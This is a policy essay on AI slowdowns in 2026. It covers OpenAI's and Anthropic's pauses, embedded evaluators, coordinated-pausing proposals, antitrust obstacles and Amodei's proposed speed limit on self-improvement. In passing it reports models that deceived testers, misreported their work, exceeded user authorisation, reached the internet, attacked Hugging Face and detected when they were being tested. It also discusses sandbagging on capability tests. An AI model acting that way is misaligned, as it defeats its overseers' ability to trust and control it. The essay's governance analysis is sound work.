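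Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI also gave up a product at the end of September, confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch had been due in October. In the company's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Giving up a launch only weeks away is a real sacrifice, but the decision covered only the release, for which OpenAI says it sets a particularly high bar.

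### Outsiders inside Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to supply the outside check that these pauses lacked. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes.

In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

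METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to black out information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, does need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

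These terms were not guaranteed. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the companies have already fallen short of full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. The restriction on model architecture supports his view, though METR can still do a great deal without that access.

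Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they reach the public. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures that have been scrutinized for decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and would treat their findings as results from a pilot. The authority also differs, because bank examiners answer to a regulator and METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

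Still, Anthropic has already invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff. METR then published an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, so it does not settle the dispute over whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. But it is useful because it comes from outside researchers who saw data the public cannot.

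### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. Safety research is exempt, so staff can spend the two weeks studying the new model or using it to work on alignment.

The trigger and the exit condition are both clear, which is not true of most of OpenAI's pauses. The boundary of the exemption is less clear, because a tool that helps researchers find out why a model misbehaves may also help them make it more capable, and somebody has to decide which purpose a project serves. Anthropic could also avoid the trigger by continuing to count a model as unfinished, since an almost finished model can do useful work too. METR's staff would be well placed to notice either problem.

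Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run goes further in one respect, because it postpones the stronger model itself. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The run is now due to start in January 2027, but as with OpenAI's pauses, the company itself judges whether its safety work has progressed far enough.

| Measure | Trigger | What stops | Length | What ends it |
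|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Some internal use, and reinforcement learning on the latest models | Two weeks for most training, until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI judges its new safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent reaches the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI fixes the flaws its agents found |
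| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Public release | Indefinite | No condition announced |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic finishes training a frontier model | Use of that model to improve future ones | 14 days | The time runs out |
| Anthropic's training delay | None; Anthropic chose the dates | Pretraining of the next flagship model | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety progress |

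### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies have made stronger promises than these and later changed them. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic promised to define each level before its models reached the one below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. By then its policy broadly described the capabilities that would require ASL-4 but did not include the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

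Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, went much further and dropped the promise to stop training if safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in an interview quoted by Futurism. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". KQ2 reports that the new policy sets what Anthropic calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". In exchange, the company promised regular, detailed reports on its models' capabilities and its plans to reduce the risks. Outsiders therefore learn more about the dangers, but Anthropic has given up a rule that could have forced it to act on them.

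Rodriguez reports that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. This is a kind of conditional commitment, and it could discourage rivals from cutting corners to gain a solo lead, since they would know that OpenAI might do the same and the lead might not last. But if it fails to deter them, two companies will have weak safeguards instead of one, and the least careful developer will have set the standard for both.

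These changes make it hard to rely on a company's promises about the distant future. Each revision had a defensible reason, usually that circumstances had changed, but circumstances will always have changed by the time a promise becomes hard to keep. There is also little sign that breaking a promise does a company much harm. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. A delay already under way is more convincing than a promise because the company is giving something up now.

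### Are these delays trivial?

Häggström thought the 14 days were grossly inadequate. He meant his estimate of 84 extra days, from six waits, to be generous. It assumes that no progress happens during the waits, and he suspects that AI may need far fewer than six more generations to escape human control.

The first assumption matters a lot because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If a new model would make research 25% faster, the work done during a 14-day wait would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so the company loses only 2.8 days. Six such waits would add up to a delay of about 17 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 7 days per wait, or 42 days over six waits. The loss approaches the full 14 days per wait only when a new model makes research many times faster.

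The waiting period does very little today. It would do more if AI's ability to improve itself jumped abruptly, which is the situation it is meant for, but even then two weeks is not long to discover that something has gone wrong. The measure still seems worthwhile as an experiment, which is what Amodei calls it. It could show whether a company can separate safety research from capabilities research in practice. Anthropic would need to know that before a longer wait, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

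Amodei calls the six-week training delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over a Chinese developer.

That is a poor measure of how much safer the world becomes, even if it is a good measure of what Anthropic is giving up. If the company is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates, then even with a complete standstill for six weeks of the year, the other 46 would bring 92 weeks of progress at the old speed. Smaller research projects also continue, so the standstill is not complete. Häggström and Amodei can both be right about the size of the delay, because it is large compared with the gap between competitors but small compared with the extra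 year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei would like longer waits but will not adopt them without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this position, while Häggström says that Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it.

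Whether a unilateral stop would work depends on how rivals see the danger. In the assurance game, a rival that sees one company stop for good does best to stop too, but in the prisoner's dilemma it races ahead. Kaplan's remark about competitors blazing ahead suggests that Anthropic expected something like the prisoner's dilemma. Stopping alone is riskier still with several rivals, because one company that keeps racing may be enough to make the others resume.

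### What a lone pause costs and what it can achieve

The evidence on what a pause costs the company is mixed so far. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. A one-day price change is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But they evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, though they might view a six-month delay differently.

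A company that falls behind may also lose influence. Amodei argues that the leading company can do more than a follower to move its rivals towards good practices, although he admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can still set an example from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front at all costs.

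The clearest benefit of the pauses so far is information. OpenAI's September pause revealed routes to the internet that its staff had not known about and a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions, so the pause also made some people outside OpenAI safer.

There is less evidence that one company's restraint spreads to others. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry, but embedding evaluators is easier to copy than a delay. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused in the summer because of incidents involving their own models, not in imitation of each other.

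The pauses have also shown that stopping frontier development is technically possible. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models, searched its systems for weaknesses and started again within 11 days. But its halts to training lasted only weeks, which is far from showing that a company could stop for a year while its competitors carried on. OpenAI also resumed each time on its own judgement.

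## How could competing companies slow down together?

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were separate decisions. To slow down together, companies would have to agree on the conditions under which they would all stop and could start again. Such an agreement might be illegal, even if all the companies wanted it.

### One failed test, several pauses

The idea that one developer's bad test result should stop the others goes back to September 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked it out for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The open letter of that March had demanded an immediate pause. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to pause only when a test found something dangerous, in five steps:

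1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers hear of the result from the developer, from a public announcement or from a third party such as an auditor. They stop work on similar models too, and restrict access to any they have already released.
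4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold. This could be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Suppose Google found that one of its models could break into well-protected computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic would then stop work on models of similar size or design, since these might soon have the same ability. Google would fall less far behind its competitors by admitting the problem than if it had to stop alone.

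In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett did not define how badly a model must fail to trigger a pause, or how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it. Most rivals could carry on if "similar" were defined narrowly, but a broad definition could stop the whole industry over a flaw found in only one model.

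They described four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, who can claim contractual penalties | The developers together |
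| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett considered voluntary pausing the easiest version to arrange and the least desirable. They eventually wanted a legal requirement, but because laws take time, they saw the most promise in a mutual auditor. However, a developer can break a pausing agreement and pay the penalty. If a company expects a three-month lead to be worth $10 billion, a $1 billion penalty will not deter it. Alaga and Schuett suggested large penalties tied to revenue.

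Companies have since carried out parts of this plan. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped some of its work and told the public. Its rivals did not stop in response, so there is still no joint pause.

The companies also have something like a mutual auditor. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job. METR has staff inside Anthropic and has reviewed OpenAI's systems, but neither company has publicly promised to stop if METR finds a dangerous capability at the other.

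### The authors' own doubts

Alaga and Schuett admitted having no empirical evidence for the benefits of coordinated pausing, and they listed many ways it could fail. A developer could train its models to pass the tests without making them safe, or release a different version from the one the auditor tested. Unsafe models may now pass the tests even if the developer doesn't try to cheat, since models such as OpenAI's Astra can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

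Companies could also abuse the pause by reporting false alarms. A leader might do this to hold back its competitors, and a lagging company might do it to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hoped that transparent tests and whistleblowers would make false reports risky.

Even if companies kept to a pause, it might achieve less than it seems to. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so companies could keep competing on capabilities through safety research. They might also improve their methods on small models during the pause, then advance suddenly when large training runs resumed. One proposal is to restrict capabilities research as well as releases, but outsiders would find limits on research harder to check.

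They also worried that public pressure would fade and that repeated false alarms would make people ignore real ones. They thought the fear of China catching up was overblown, partly because they did not expect US developers to pause long enough for that to happen. Their greatest legal concern was antitrust law.

### Longer and longer gaps

A slowdown could also follow a set schedule instead of depending on a failed test. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum gap between a company's frontier releases. The gap would start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Minor updates would not count as releases.

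The post puts the pace of frontier releases at one every four to six weeks. This is how a 12-week ceiling would affect a company that would otherwise release a model every five weeks:

| Gap between releases | Minimum length (weeks) | Actual length (weeks) | Total delay so far (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 2nd | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3rd | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 4th | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5th | 10 | 10 | 9 |
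| 6th | 12 | 12 | 16 |

The minimums of two and four weeks have no effect, because the company would have waited five weeks anyway. After the sixth gap it is 16 weeks behind its old schedule, and from then on it releases about four models a year instead of ten. The post also mentions delaying the next release by two weeks, which would be stricter. If the growing delays were added to the usual five weeks, the company would be 42 weeks behind after the same six gaps.

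Starting small makes it less risky to trust a rival. If one company cheats, those that keep to the schedule lose only a few weeks at first. They would notice quickly because release dates are public, and could then shorten the gaps between their own releases again.

Controlling release dates is also a poor way to slow frontier development, because companies can keep training models and using them internally between releases. They could instead set a minimum gap between training runs, but outsiders cannot see when a run begins, so evaluators embedded in the companies would have to confirm the timing.

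The post suggests that the schedule would not really need government intervention. That seems optimistic, because competitors who agree on when to release their products risk an antitrust case.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, describes two ways a court could judge an agreement to slow down. If the agreement's only purpose is to restrict competition, it is illegal *per se*, and a safety justification is unlikely to save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

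A joint slowdown could count as a restriction on output, like a deal between carmakers to build fewer cars. A carmaker that cuts production alone loses customers to the others, but if all of them cut production, the customers have nowhere else to go. Similarly, if every AI company agreed to hold back improvements, customers could not switch to a better model. The companies want to slow down together so that they don't lose customers to each other, but leaving customers without a better option is also what makes the agreement legally suspect.

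Companies that agree to slow down for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert says this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition, while another says the rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation.

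Companies can reduce the antitrust risk if each sets its own pace. Holland & Knight's lawyers think a court would view companies much more favorably if they fund safety research together but decide their timetables separately. Alaga and Schuett also saw a possible conflict with EU law, and suggested that developers commit to pausing without discussing it with one another and let an auditor relay the test results.

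This advice is awkward for anyone who wants conditional commitments. If Anthropic offers to slow down provided that OpenAI does, and OpenAI accepts, each company gets the assurance it needs, but the exchange looks a lot like an agreement.

### What a waiver would change

In September Amodei asked the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Such a waiver would let companies compare dangers and discuss standards with less fear that a plaintiff would use the talks against them, but it would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow down. By October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'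 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption, but regulators can publish guidance on the kinds of cooperation they do not intend to challenge. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a letter about a specific plan. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, though it might persuade a judge.

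Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies assured companies they could share technical information about cyber threats.

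A similar statement for AI could protect the kind of warning Alaga and Schuett proposed, in which a company tells its rivals about a dangerous capability. It would be much less likely to protect the rivals' agreement to pause in response.

Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

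Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to give the public more confidence in its safety. He is probably right about outside evaluators and stricter testing, which each company can adopt alone, but a common speed limit requires companies to act together.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI). They allege in a federal court in California that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

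The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to the AI employees' letter of July, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They object to companies agreeing on restraint with one another, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

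Four executives can all say that the industry should slow down without promising one another anything, so the evidence of an agreement looks thin. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the companies had adopted a schedule of lengthening gaps. A vague understanding is therefore legally safer than a precise pact, but it gives each company less reason to trust the others.

SpaceXAI tried to split its part of the case from the rest and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether anyone had broken the law, but the case may still make company lawyers nervous about further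 talks, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies that develop and deploy frontier models are to do four things:

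1. Monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing them.

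The White House AI accord does not limit how fast a company trains its models, how capable they become or when it releases them. Trump had already rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. The accord also treats safety as each company's separate job, stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. In a joint slowdown, a company would also have to respond to dangers found in its rivals' models.

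The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which may be the most useful clause for a later slowdown. The Accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could judge equally dangerous models differently. If the meetings produced a shared definition of a failed test, the companies would have the trigger that Alaga and Schuett left open, but they would still have to promise to stop when a model failed. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and his signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law.

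### The Asilomar precedent

Competing scientists have paused together before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause covered two kinds of experiments, while other genetic research continued. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

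The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the following year.

The moratorium worked without a law or a treaty, but it was an easier case than AI. Berg and his colleagues could name the experiments they feared, and the delay cost the scientists little money. Biologists also had to publish their results to get credit for them, so anyone who ignored the moratorium couldn't have claimed credit without revealing what they had done. AI companies can sell access to a model without revealing how they made it.

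Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives Boeing as an example of the harm commercial pressure can do. Boeing hid the limitations of the 737 Max in its hurry to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. The biologists faced less of this pressure, partly because of when they acted. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the pause had ended. A moratorium might have been much harder to arrange if he and his colleagues had already had investors.

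Asilomar is better evidence for a narrow, temporary restriction than for a general slowdown. The closest equivalent in AI might be an agreement not to use a new model to build its successor until outsiders have tested it.

### Developers outside the circle

Several important companies have not joined even the modest commitments made so far. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the leaders of Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Not signing does not necessarily mean that Microsoft is opposed, because its leadership has also called for limits on AI. No Chinese developer signed either. Meta did sign, but its chief executive was not among the four leaders who endorsed pacing on 12 September.

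In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, opposes letting a small group of companies with similar commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

Anthropic has endorsed a slower pace, but it was still developing more advanced systems in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. That month, four nonprofits asked a California state court to bar Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's company from developing or deploying new models. Four of these five companies also face a separate lawsuit alleging that they agreed to slow down.

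Developers outside a pact could quickly undo a slowdown. If an outsider is three months behind the pact's members and they halve their speed while it continues at full speed, it catches up in six months. If they stop completely, it catches up in three. It might take longer because it would have fewer new ideas to copy from the leaders, but the pact gives its members no power over it. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace AI because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

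## What would a national government have to require?

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. A law would bind that company too. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made a deal with each other.

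A law would also help the government negotiate abroad. An American president who offers China a joint slowdown needs the power to make OpenAI, Google and the others slow down. The White House Accord does not give the president that power, because nobody can enforce it. In a September letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

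### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlines what such a law should contain. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, nevertheless summarises the five principles in useful detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company must assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before releasing it. It must tell the public about serious incidents, but may show the most sensitive material only to regulators or independent evaluators.
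2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and loss of control. They also probe how well the company protects its model weights. The government may block training, internal use or release if it finds the risk unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must give outside assessors employee-like access. The assessors could work for the government or for private bodies that it licenses.
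4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that a company needs to cross them. It blocks models that are too capable for the safeguards around them.

The second principle lets the government block a model if it finds the model's risk unacceptable. The fifth also lets it block a model that poses no imminent danger, because the company's safeguards have fallen behind. An agency might, for instance, bar any company from training a model that can run a month-long research project unaided until that company can protect the model's weights from foreign spies. Companies that solved their safety problems early could then go faster than the rest, whereas a cap on computing power would hold them all back equally. Amodei prefers blocking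 models to capping computing power.

An agency cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet, though. To block training, it would have to predict the model's abilities from its size and its predecessors, or inspect unfinished versions. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that case-by-case regulation would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports.

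Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but does not see how to write a rule that an unwilling company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. His concern seems right if the first principle is applied alone. It is harder to mislead someone stationed on site, so the first principle's usefulness may depend on the third.

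Anthropic also may not push hard for all this. By early November it had shared a much weaker draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it foreseeably threatened a near-term disaster, defined as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

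The fifth principle is meant to let an agency hold a model back merely because safeguards are lagging, and that draft would not allow it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked the essay but predicts that Anthropic will go on opposing strong safety legislation. Amodei says passing his principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock's prediction would be wrong if Anthropic publicly backed a bill with a real speed limit.

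### How the waiting period would work

The fourth principle is the most concrete limit on speed. It would work roughly like this:

1. A company finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, it may not use that model to improve future frontier models. It can still use its older models for this.
3. Staff study the new model in the meantime. There would probably be narrow exceptions that let them use it for alignment, security and other safety work.
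4. The company may then put the model to work on its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait, and Amodei would allow it to do so substantially.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He considers it dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement. Current models cannot do that, but he thinks they may be able to soon. He argues in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that even a limited wait would prevent a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. That is also the reasoning behind Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

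Lawmakers would have to define "significantly more capable." They could go by the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure. But developers often improve a model a great deal after its main training run, and better algorithms can make a new model stronger than an older one that used more computation. Tests of what a model can do measure capability more directly, but a company could train its model to do badly on them.

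The baseline for the comparison also matters. Suppose the law covered any model that scored at least 10% higher than the one before it. A company could build eight models in a row that each scored 9% higher, and nearly double its score without ever having to wait. If the law instead compared each model with the last one that had served a full wait, the second model would trigger the rule because it would score almost 19% higher than that baseline.

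A company could also technically comply with the rule but evade its purpose by having the new model write training data, code or research plans, then passing them to an older model that the rule doesn't cover. To prevent this, the law would have to restrict the new model's outputs as well as the model itself. Embedded evaluators could watch for this, as well as for capabilities research relabelled as safety work and models that never count as finished, which are the weak points of Anthropic's 14-day version.

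Even honest compliance may gain less time than Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI development might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The gain is small because, as with Anthropic's 14 days, research continues with an older model, which in their analysis is only slightly behind the new one.

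Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If longer waits kept adding delay at the same rate, each wait would have to last about six months to gain one year. These figures are rough because they come from one model of something that has never happened. But the reason for the shortfall is convincing, and it makes the agency's power to extend the wait more important than the initial length Congress sets. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the whole package would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line".

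### Building the brakes before using them

Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* notes that a slowdown could gain time for alignment research and other precautions, such as better security at biological laboratories. The piece introduces an essay by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, who want the country to prepare for a slowdown before it decides whether to start one.

A made-up example shows why building the ability to slow down is attractive. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a slowdown will prove necessary. Slowing down means a loss of 10, being unable to slow down when it is necessary means a loss of 100, and building the ability to slow down means a loss of 1. Slowing down now has a certain loss of 10, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 5. Building the ability and using it only if necessary has an expected loss of 1.5, which is 1 for building it plus 0.5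 for the 5% chance of losing 10.

So someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can still favour preparing for one. The argument fails if officials recognise the danger too late, or recognise it in time but are unwilling to act. Those who want to stop well before the danger appears believe a slowdown has to begin early to do any good, and if they are right, the argument is also weaker.

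Amodei's first three principles would mostly build the ability to slow down, by giving the government information, trained testers and the power to block a model. The waiting period would slow companies slightly right away. A legislator persuaded by the case for preparation but not by Amodei could pass the first three now. The other two could go into the same law but stay inactive until an agency or Congress activated them, making them a conditional commitment.

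### What US law does now

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and not punish whistleblowers. New York also relies mainly on published plans and incident reports. Neither law limits how quickly a company may train more capable models.

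No federal statute sets a pace either, but several bills are before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes Anthropic's draft and the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What the government could stop |
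|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Introduced in July; under revision | Dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate | Release of any advanced model without a licence |
| Anthropic's draft | Shared privately with members of Congress | Release or use of a model that poses a near-term risk of mass harm, with a judge's approval |
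| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | In committee in both chambers | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced development until federal rules are in place |

The revised FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing recursive self-improvement by name. It would require companies to disclose and audit such work, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This would help the government see how fast recursive self-improvement was progressing but would not slow it.

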